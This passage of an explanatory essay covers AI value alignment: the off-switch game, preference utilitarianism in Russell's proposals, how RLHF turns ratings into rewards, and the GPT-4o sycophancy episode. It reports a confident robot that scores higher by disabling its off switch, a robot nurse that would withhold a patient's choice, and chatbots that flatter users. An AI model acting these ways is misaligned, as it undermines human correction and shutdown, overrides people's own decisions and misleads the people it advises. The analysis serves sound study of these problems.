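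- throw it out: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switch off: 0
- tell her and wait, if she always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting scores highest because she stops the robot only when it is about to do something she would regret. A robot trying to maximise her utility therefore has a reason to leave its switch alone, even if it is fairly confident about the box. This depends on her choice carrying information about what she prefers. If the switch worked at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

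But people make mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly 40 per cent of the time, whatever is in the box. She then lets the robot go ahead with probability 0.6 if the box contains clutter and 0.4 if it contains letters. The robot puts the chance of clutter at 0.6, so waiting now scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−10) = 2, the same as not asking. The table compares this robot with one that puts the chance of clutter at 0.9.

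| | Chance of clutter 0.6 | Chance of clutter 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the box out without asking | 2 | 8 |
| Wait, if she never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Wait, if she errs 10 per cent of the time | 5 | 8 |
| Wait, if she errs 40 per cent of the time | 2 | 5 |

With these payoffs, the robot gains by waiting only if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. By its own estimate, a very confident robot with a fallible owner does better if it disables the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that disabling it is sometimes right. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

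Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because then it would be useless in the attic. The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about the box only from her. If it could disable the switch first and read the papers afterwards, it might do that. So the game gives a good reason to build uncertainty into machines, but it doesn't guarantee that a machine will obey its owner. The machine has less reason to obey as it becomes more certain, which is when people would most want a guarantee.

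### What makes her choice a mistake

In the game, the widow errs when she picks the option with the lower utility for her. Her own preferences set the standard, but the robot can't see them, only her instruction to keep the box. A machine that assumed people never err would often misread what they want. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses after making a bad move. The machine would conclude that he wanted to lose. To avoid this, Russell says, it must take account of how human minds actually work.

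Mistakes are easy to identify in chess, because nearly everyone who plays is trying to win and the rules determine which moves lose. It is harder to tell whether the widow is making a mistake if her box turns out to hold gas bills from 1987 and she says to keep them. She may have misheard what was in it, in which case she'll correct herself when she sees the bills. Or she may know what they are and want them because her husband wrote on the envelopes. An engineer who values tidiness might class that wish as sentimental bias and count it as an error. The robot would then have a reason to clear the attic while she was out.

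Her decision to keep the bills is the same behaviour on both readings. To call it a mistake, the engineer needs a view on which reasons for keeping an old bill are good enough, or at least on whether to go by her judgment on the stairs or her judgment after a week's thought.

She may also be undecided, like the woman choosing between nursing and carpentry. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The robot in the attic divides its probabilities between 10 and −10, so it leaves out the possibility that she has no settled preference about her husband's papers.

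### The case for following preferences

John Harsanyi, the economist who proved the theorem about adding up utilities, gave the classic defence of leaving such matters to her. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he called his view the principle of preference autonomy. When we decide what is good or bad for someone, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He was arguing against people who judge a life by its pleasure, and against the philosopher G. E. Moore, who judged it by states of mind such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replied that people also want things outside their own minds. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased. He also saw no way to prove that people should want only the states of mind on Moore's list.

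Harsanyi went by people's informed preferences rather than their every whim, so mistakes such as asking for the wrong drug are corrected. But the correction has to come from the person's own point of view. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi recalls that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather suffer and think clearly. Most patients would take the drugs. A machine that followed each patient's informed preference would have been right about all of them. One that maximised pleasure would have sedated Freud, and one that put clear thinking first would have left the other patients in agony.

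Russell also answers critics who ask what gives "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" the right to decide on a machine's values. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, prints Russell's answer, which comes from the book. Russell says that "putting in values" is the mistake he wants to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and errors could be catastrophic. His machines would instead learn a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth, to predict which life that person would prefer. They wouldn't need to settle whether individualists or communitarians are right. For example, an action that affected only communitarians would follow their preferences.

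This is a strong argument, especially for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. A company that built its staff's idea of a good life into a popular assistant could impose it on hundreds of millions of people who had never agreed to it. With Russell's design, their complaints would at least count as evidence that the machine was wrong. But the design still contains a value judgment, that everyone's preferences count and the machine should weigh them together. Suppose a believer puts God's law above what anyone wants, including what she wants herself. The machine would treat her faith as one preference among billions. Russell can rightly say that this treats her as well as it treats anyone else, but she has no reason to regard it as neutral.

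### A patient who refuses out of fear

Wright (2023) objects to Russell's proposal on Kantian grounds in *Humanity Compatible*. Wright describes a patient who declines a treatment because he fears the pain, although he knows the treatment would serve his overall good. Economists' theory of preferences seems to imply that he has made a mistake that better information would correct, but he already has the information. Kantians find it more plausible that he is acting irrationally, by giving in to fear when he knows what he ought to do.

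Wright worries that Russell's machine would decide the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate him into having it. The off-switch game suggests this worry is reasonable. Suppose a robot nurse has the same payoffs as the robot in the attic and is 90 per cent sure that the treatment would be better for the patient. If it also estimates that frightened people choose wrongly more than 10 per cent of the time, it scores higher by not giving him the choice.

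Harsanyi's test doesn't protect the patient either, because it covers what would be good for him but not who should decide. Harsanyi said that a drug addict's real preference is whatever he decides after careful reflection, even if he lacks the willpower to act on it. This respects the wishes of addicts who want to stop, and of those who have thought about it and want to carry on. But the frightened patient's careful judgement favours the treatment.

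A defender of preferences can reply that the patient also prefers not to be tricked, perhaps strongly. Harsanyi thought that people attach some utility to free choice. If the widow in the attic valued being asked at 1, waiting would score 3 when she errs 40 per cent of the time, and the robot would ask. Wright anticipates this reply, and says that such a machine would at best treat the patient like a child who won't take her medicine. That seems right, because a large enough expected benefit would still outweigh his refusal. When a doctor respects a competent patient's refusal, that respect doesn't depend on the size of the benefit.

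Wright's own machine would respect the patient's will first and help him overcome his fear second. This order is better, but the help needs a limit, because a machine that was very good at calming people could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. To say which kinds of calming are fair and which are manipulation, Wright would need an account of how to treat a person who is making up his mind. A preferentist would need one too, and couldn't get it just by asking which method produces the preference that is easiest to satisfy.

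### Christians and lions

Machines also have to deal with conflicts between people. Russell considers a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. If she cares little about others, Robbie will steal for her when nobody can detect it, and will cut in line at the checkout whenever the law allows. Russell thinks the machine itself must take other people's preferences into account, though nobody would buy a robot that gave its owner no special attention. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, replies that if everyone had a loyal robot, the robots would watch one another, much as people do now.

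The simplest way to combine people's preferences is to add them up. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs. They point out that people may then mislead the robot about what they want in order to get a larger share. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, objects to adding up preferences even when everyone is honest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he asks why such a machine should not feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators want to watch.

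If one Christian's preference for staying alive has a weight of 1,000 and each spectator's preference for the show has a weight of 1, then 50,000 spectators outweigh him by 49,000. Raising his weight to 100,000 would save him from this crowd, but not if more than 100,000 people were also watching on television. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarianism treats individuals much as a study of national petrol consumption treats petrol tanks, where the analyst measures what each one contains and then has no further interest in which is which.

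Tasioulas's second objection is that ethics also asks what people's preferences should be. He returns to it in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, where he complains that Russell's book reaches the question only in its last few pages. A man who notices that he enjoys his colleagues' failures might wonder whether he ought to stop. Russell's machine could predict which attitude he would prefer to have after thinking about it, and might well be right. But he wants to know whether it is wrong to enjoy other people's failures, and a prediction of his own conclusion would help him only if it came with the reasons.

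### Leaving malice out of the sum

Harsanyi thought the sum must exclude all clearly antisocial preferences, such as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". If the Roman spectators' cruelty counts for zero, the sum favours the Christian by 1,000. Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems for his design and refers readers to Harsanyi. In *Human Compatible* he favours discounting the wish to see others suffer, and considers doing something similar for envy.

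Other utilitarians have also amended the sum. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. The economist James Mirrlees proposed ignoring some effects of this kind, when Mr A could simply decide not to be unhappy about what she reads. Peter Hammond went further and revised people's utilities to take account of rights, among other things, but admitted that the result might "bear little relation to individual preferences". It is hard to see why anyone should call that a preference theory.

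Excluding malicious preferences doesn't fully protect the Christian, because some spectators may bear him no ill will. Some may just admire the lions, and others may sincerely believe that the gods will send rain if he dies. Russell discusses a similar case in his exchange with Gardels. If someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, he says, your right to life wins "every time". Most people would agree, but Russell has introduced a right that a sum of preferences can't guarantee, because the preferences of enough believers would outweigh yours, whatever finite weight your life is given.

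Harsanyi could protect the Christian with a rule. He thought people should follow the general rules that would produce the most utility if everyone knew about them. A rule that let people break promises whenever it was slightly useful would make them insecure and discourage them from relying on one another, and he defended stable rights in the same way. This improves on judging each visit to the arena separately, but it works best when anyone might be the next victim. If the majority are sure that only Christians will ever face the lions, they won't feel insecure, and the argument for a rule to protect Christians becomes much weaker.

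### Whether preferences can exclude themselves

A preferentist would like to derive the rule against malice from preferences, since otherwise he has used some other standard to decide which preferences count. He can't derive it by appealing to better information, because a sadist may know all the facts, reason carefully and still want to hurt people. Harsanyi conceded that, by his own definition, antisocial preferences may well be a person's true preferences.

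Another possibility is to consult people's moral preferences. Heath (1988) quotes Harsanyi's distinction between personal preferences, which may favour oneself and one's family, and moral preferences, which come from a serious attempt to give everyone's interests the same weight. Someone who weighs everyone equally can't favour the spectators for being friends, but can still count their enjoyment. Somebody who imagined an equal chance of being each person in the arena would have one chance in 50,001 of being the Christian, and might accept that risk to see the show.

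The machine could instead ask everyone whether it should count cruel preferences. Today most people would probably say no, which is a good practical reason to program it to ignore them. But a Roman crowd might have said yes. To disqualify their answer as cruel, the machine would already need the rule that the vote was supposed to establish. If it counted their answer, the Christian's protection would depend on how many Romans enjoyed watching people die.

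Harsanyi instead argued that morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on a view about what goodwill requires rather than on what anybody prefers. Harsanyi noted that J. J. C. Smart, also a utilitarian, disagreed with him about excluding such preferences. A record of how much a sadist wants his pleasure can't settle their disagreement over whether it counts.

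Resentment shows the difficulty more clearly. One worker resents her employer for cheating her of her wages and wants him punished, while another resents a colleague for being better at the job. Harsanyi's list includes resentment without distinguishing these cases, yet a machine that ignored the cheated worker's resentment would favor the employer who cheated her. To tell the cases apart, the machine would need a way to determine who had been treated unfairly. Harsanyi praised the philosopher Leonard Nelson for separating legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, but regretted that Nelson had given no clear criterion, and left the problem for another occasion.

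Russell can accept a few moral rules of this kind. His main concern is keeping control of very capable machines, and he points out that a machine could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe. A ban on satisfying cruel preferences also imposes far less than a complete theory of the good life would. But it is still a value chosen by the designers, and their reason for including it would hold even if most people wanted it removed.

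### Animals

Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences. A machine that followed it would protect a hen from a painful life only to the extent that people care about hens. Many people do, so the hen would get some protection. But shoppers also like cheap eggs, and few of them ever see the inside of a barn. If people stopped caring about hens altogether, the machine would have no reason to protect them, even though the hens would suffer just as much. Tasioulas criticises the long habit of valuing animals only for their use to humans or their part in human life.

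A preference utilitarian can count the preferences of animals as well as humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* argues that a mouse in pain has an implicit preference for the pain to stop, even if it has no concept of itself and can't put the wish into words. On this view, the hens' preferences would count directly. That would change Russell's machine a lot, since there are several times as many chickens as people, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh a hen's discomfort against the price of eggs.

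Polling people about whether to include the hens wouldn't be neutral, because only people would have a vote. Giving the hens a vote would already include them. A machine needs a rule for whose preferences count before it can add them up, and the reason for counting a hen's is that it can suffer, whether or not anyone would prefer to ignore its suffering.

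## A rated pair of chatbot answers and the reasons the rating leaves out

Russell's machine would learn from everything people do, whereas today's chatbots learned much of their manner from people saying which of two answers is better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release. Developers now combine it with other methods, such as training on maths problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

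Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can reheat rice that sat on the counter overnight. Answer A tells him to throw it out, because reheating doesn't destroy the toxin that some bacteria leave in rice, and adds that it's a shame after all his cooking. Answer B curtly and wrongly tells him that a few minutes in the microwave will make it safe. Most people who know about rice would pick A, which is both accurate and warm.

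### From a rating to a reward

OpenAI described the process in unusual detail when it turned GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by testing how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings. The contractors first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then compared answers that the models had written to about 33,000 prompts.

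A rater saw between four and nine answers to each prompt. She scored each one from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To train the reward model, which scores new answers, the researchers used only which answer in each pair ranked higher, and they dropped ties. So the training record of a rater's opinion about the rice contains only the question, the two answers and the fact that A won.

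Most developers fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes out in full. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β set at 1 and the reward in place of expected utility. It makes the gap between the scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that A wins. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A, the gap is:

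r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The computer finds this gap by trial and error. For each comparison, it works out the probability that the reward model gave to the winning answer, and takes minus the logarithm of that probability as a penalty. It then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. With 70 raters out of 100 choosing A, the penalty is lowest at a gap of 0.85:

| Reward gap | Predicted share choosing A | Average penalty |
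|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 |

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so 3 and 2.15 fit the data as well as 0.85 and 0. The scores therefore don't show whether either answer is good. Lambert points out that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the one beside it. If both answers had told the man to eat the rice, the politer one would probably have won. The formula also gives the same gap whether 70 per cent of a crowd firmly prefer A or everybody is unsure and would pick A seven times out of ten.

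In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates anything at this point. Since a chatbot may find odd ways to score well, the researchers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The algorithm then maximises the average of:

reward − k × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability)

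The number k sets how strongly the penalty limits changes to the chatbot. At the exact optimum, training would multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(0.85/k). If the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer beforehand and k is 0.1, the odds become about 4,800 to 1. Ouyang and colleagues used a k of only 0.02, which allows much larger changes. Real training stops well short of the optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction, so a chatbot doesn't give answers in proportion to their support among raters. This is welcome in the rice example because the majority was right.

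### Two raters with one record

Suppose two of the raters who chose A were Ana, who cares only about accuracy, and Ben, who cares only about warmth. Their recorded ratings are identical. They then rate a different pair, in which answer C curtly tells the man to throw the rice out and answer D very kindly tells him to microwave it. Ana picks C and Ben picks D, a difference no one could have predicted from their first ratings.

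The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have a model that states the difference exactly, which they set out in *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013). It describes each option by its properties. A person has a set M of properties that motivate her, and a weighing relation that ranks bundles of properties. She prefers one option to another when the weighing relation ranks its bundle of motivating properties higher:

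x is at least as good as y for her exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

Ana's M contains only accuracy and Ben's contains only warmth, so they are comparing different things:

| Pair | What Ana compares | What Ben compares |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | accuracy with nothing | warmth with nothing |
| C and D | accuracy with nothing | nothing with warmth |

They could even share a weighing relation that ranks either accuracy or warmth above having neither. They would then differ only in which properties they care about. A third rater, Cleo, might care about both and give accuracy more weight. She would agree with Ana about both pairs, but she would prefer A to C for its warmth, while Ana would be indifferent.

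Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical assumption about which sets of motives are possible, a person's preferences fit a single weighing relation if they meet two conditions. She must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And if a new property starts to motivate her but neither option has it, her ranking of those options must stay the same. The model can then predict how a change of motive affects her choices. If Ben gets food poisoning and begins to care about accuracy as well, his weighing relation, unlike his old ratings alone, determines whether he switches from D to C.

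A defender of RLHF can reply that the developers should show Ana and Ben the second pair. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of remedy can't work in general, because asking which answer is better forces a complicated judgement into a single yes or no, and no amount of preference data can make up for what this loses. That claim is too strong for Ana and Ben, because one more comparison separates them. But somebody has to think of that comparison, and two answers to an ordinary question differ in far more ways than accuracy and warmth. More data also won't help if the raters can't see the property that matters. A rater who has never heard of the toxin can't reward an answer for being right about it, and neither can 1,000 more raters like her.

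Finer ratings also leave out the raters' reasons. Lambert describes forms on which raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale. Ana and Ben might both mark A as much better, but for different reasons. Developers also usually reduce these marks to a winner and a loser. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2 but stopped doing so for Llama 3, because it helped less once the team had more data.

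Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a rating comes from a three-stage process. The rater first evaluates each answer by several standards, such as accuracy and warmth. She then commensurates the results, weighing them against one another to get a ranking, and finally decides. Evaluating can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an answer about rice is helpful, she has to work out whether the man wants a safe dinner or just permission to eat the one he has.

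In this model, the weighing can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose a rater compares two drafts of a eulogy, one moving but wrong about the year of a wedding, the other correct but flat. She might have no view about which is better. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so she has to choose anyway. If the form allows ties and the developers drop them, as OpenAI did, her uncertainty disappears from the data.

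Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the three stages as a description of people, but they don't report an experiment that tests it. They also allow that people often skip stages out of habit, as a rater surely does by her two-hundredth pair of the day. This allowance is realistic, but it makes the proposal hard to refute. Better evidence supports the more general idea that people build some of their preferences when asked for them.

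### Whether the preference was there before the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic experiments in 1971, in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered people pairs of gambles with nearly the same average payoff. In each pair, one gamble offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a lower chance of a big one. For example:

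| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the gambles in six such pairs. Later they imagined owning each gamble and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare.

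These answers are hard to combine into one ranking. Suppose a student chooses the safe bet but would sell it for $4, and wants $6 for the long shot. If those prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who set a price start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and don't adjust it enough for the risk of losing. When people choose between the bets, the chance of winning counts for more.

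They found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers playing with their own money at a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to show that the effect had no bearing on economics, but in 1979 they reported that it persisted despite their attempts to remove it, which included using real payments.

If raters are like these gamblers, a company could get different preferences from the same person depending on whether it collects scores or choices. A rater scoring answer D alone might give it a high mark for kindness. If she saw it beside C, she would notice that the two contradict each other about the microwave, and she might look up which was right. Lambert similarly worries that the layout of the options affects people's choices and that labelling many examples in a row may change what a rater prefers.

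Plott later defended stable preferences with what he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people do have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. In a 1990 experiment, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with people who had reversed their preferences and took money from them at each round. The reversals largely stopped after a few rounds. Many preferences also don't depend on how people are asked. Nearly everybody would choose a certain $16 over a certain $4, and would also put a higher price on it.

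The reply is right that not every preference is made up on the spot. Raters who know about the toxin would probably prefer A to B however they were asked, since A is better in both respects. How they are asked matters more when they have to weigh one good against another, as with C and D. But the trading experiment doesn't show that the traders had a consistent ranking all along, since they may have made one up when inconsistency began to cost them money. Raters also rarely get that kind of feedback, because nobody tells them whether the man was ill.

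### Marking against a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that when raters pick an answer, they are mostly judging how well it meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than reporting what they like. Similarly, a dog show judge can give first prize to a poodle for being a good example of its breed, even if she prefers her own mongrel. The standard comes first, and the rating is evidence of what it requires. On this view, people who describe RLHF as a way of satisfying preferences have misunderstood it.

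OpenAI's instructions to its raters support this. The company asked raters to favor answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. When Ouyang and colleagues collected the training data, they told raters to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, they told raters that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. A very helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful, but not on a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. So a friendly, detailed plan for using up the rice, with a dangerous mistake about storing it, might win during training and lose in the evaluation, even if the rater's own tastes hadn't changed.

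A preferentist will ask who chose the standard. Ouyang and colleagues say they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluation because these are what they really care about, and they describe InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and researchers. The standard therefore seems to come from the company's preferences. That is how it originated, but the researchers presumably had reasons for wanting truthful answers, such as the harm that false ones do, and those reasons would still count against a company that preferred its chatbot to lie. Ratings can't settle whether reasons have this authority, which is the old dispute about the radio man.

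The standard also leaves a lot open. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In an earlier project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate. Some of this disagreement must be error, because comparing long answers is tiring, but some is probably taste. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites his readers to say which is better, which they can't work out from an instruction to be helpful, truthful and harmless.

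Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters apply the values they are told to apply or their own. InstructGPT's raters also sometimes had to guess what the user wanted, because they were judging answers to requests that other people had written. A rating therefore combines the rater's judgement by the given standard, guesses about the user and personal preferences, in proportions that vary with the question. The standard almost entirely determines the rating for the rice question but has very little effect on the one for the goldfish question.

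Researchers seldom say which of these they are trying to capture. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and answered the same set of questions about each. They found that:

- 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values
- 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9 per cent based values on principles
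- 90 per cent treated values as measurable
- 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation
- 91 per cent did not say which group of people's values they had in mind

These figures probably overstate how far preferences dominate the whole field. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cited four well-known ones, including the InstructGPT paper. Three of the four have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles, so work that cites them is likely to use preferences too. Two readers also agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is modestly better than chance when most papers get the same answer. Still, even if only half the papers on value alignment left "values" undefined, researchers would have trouble saying whether Ana or Ben was the better rater.

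### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with people and praised them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what happened in two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. According to the second, the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

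OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked like improvements. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model, and later called that the wrong decision.

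This fits the distinction between liking an answer and judging it. InstructGPT's raters followed written instructions and mostly read strangers' questions. A user who presses thumbs-up has no instructions and is rating a chatbot that has just praised him. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Using a different rater might reduce sycophancy. The GPT-4o episode suggests that the question is worth asking, but it is weak evidence about causes, because OpenAI was reporting on its own mistake and gave no figures for how much the buttons had contributed.

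Paid raters also like agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* cites experiments by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at a significant rate. So written instructions help, but they don't remove this preference.

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how people respond to such answers, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives. People who got sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to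 use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would have made its chatbot worse at helping people end a quarrel.

Making a chatbot warmer may make it less accurate, so it may be hard to satisfy both Ana and Ben. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. On tasks involving facts, medical advice and conspiracy theories, the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially if the user said he was sad. The models learned from rewritten answers rather than from ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect, but it does show that rewarding warmth could do harm even if nobody wanted less accuracy.

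RLHF can enlarge a small bias in the ratings. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise similar answers 55 per cent of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer before training, and k is 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the chatbot would write it 88 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of idealised case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and reports experiments in which the amplification went in the predicted direction. It concludes that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves and not from a failure to model them. A more accurate reward model would therefore reproduce the bias more closely.

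The paper also proposes a correction to the reward and proves that it is the best one under the paper's assumptions, but the experiments don't test it. Anyone using the correction would first have to decide which kinds of agreement count as sycophancy, since agreeing with a user who says the Earth is round is fine. They couldn't rely on the ratings to decide this, because the ratings are what need correcting.

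A preferentist has a good answer to part of this. The man with the rice doesn't want to be ill, so he likes answer D only because of a false belief, and he would prefer the truth if he were informed. Many ChatGPT users complained about the flattery once they noticed it, and those complaints also expressed preferences. An assistant that followed people's considered wishes instead of their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would have avoided much of the trouble.

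The quarrels are harder cases. Someone who has treated a friend badly might know all the facts, think the matter over and still prefer a chatbot that takes his side. A standard for good advice could still require the chatbot to be honest with him, because what he does next affects the friend. She can't rate the answer, and the chatbot has heard only his side of the story.

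## People who have learned to want little, and preferences changed by AI

If a person has grown used to having very little, even her considered wishes can mislead an adviser. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes two such women in India. Vasanti's husband drank, gambled and beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but she also thought wives had to put up with such things, and she stayed for years. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would stay.

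A preference is adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting her wants to what she can get. Jon Elster made the idea famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, but if welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping them from him does him no harm.

Suppose Jayamma wants no more than the wage she gets, while a woman at another kiln wants equal pay and gets it. A preference theory of welfare implies that, as far as pay goes, they fare equally well, because both have what they want. If Jayamma fares worse, satisfying her preference doesn't show that she fares well, and anyone who judges that she fares worse must be using another test. An official who measured only satisfaction could make sure Jayamma's wage meets her wants either by raising her wage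 or by keeping her wants low, and keeping them low costs less.

Measuring pain would not help. Nussbaum's chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* opens with a woman recalling a doctor who was upset by the filth in the women's quarters of a house. She says he was right to be upset but wrong to think that the dirt caused the women constant pain, because people with little regard for themselves don't see neglect as unjust and so aren't hurt by it.

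Everybody adjusts their wants to what is possible, so adjustment alone can't be what is wrong. Nussbaum points out that a child who wants to fly like a bird is probably better off when she gets over it. To tell harmful adjustments from harmless ones, Nussbaum uses a list of central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and free from violence. Flying is not on the list. In a 2001 article with the same title as the chapter, she concludes that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) links this approach to perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better than others whatever people happen to want. A preferentist would rather improve Jayamma's preferences than overrule them with a list.

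### What better information would change

The usual improvement is to use informed preferences. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings all the relevant facts to mind. Brandt counted the desires that survive as rational. In 1986 Peter Railton suggested that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

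Railton asks what an informed version of a person would want for her actual self, because the two have different needs. For example, a version of her who knew a city perfectly wouldn't need a map, but she would want her actual self, who doesn't know the city, to carry one.

The repair works for the fox if he falsely believes that sweet grapes are sour. It does less for Jayamma, who may have made no such mistake. She may know exactly what the men earn and be right that the kiln won't change. If so, she has reason to be resigned to lower pay. Hearing about a fairer kiln might lead her to want equal pay, or it might only make her miserable about something she can't change.

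It is also unclear how much information she should have. A diner who vividly pictured the digestion of every mouthful might lose his appetite, though there was nothing wrong with wanting dinner. Brandt's test therefore needs a limit on which facts are relevant, and a fact can't count as relevant just because it would change what someone wants, since the facts about digestion would then count.

In 1994 Sobel argued that to compare whole lives, a person would have to know what each one is like from the inside, but that living one life changes how she experiences the next. After forty years in a convent, she wouldn't experience a nightclub the way a regular does. Erasing her memory between lives would solve that problem, but to compare them she would have to recover all her memories at once, and nobody can say what she would want then.

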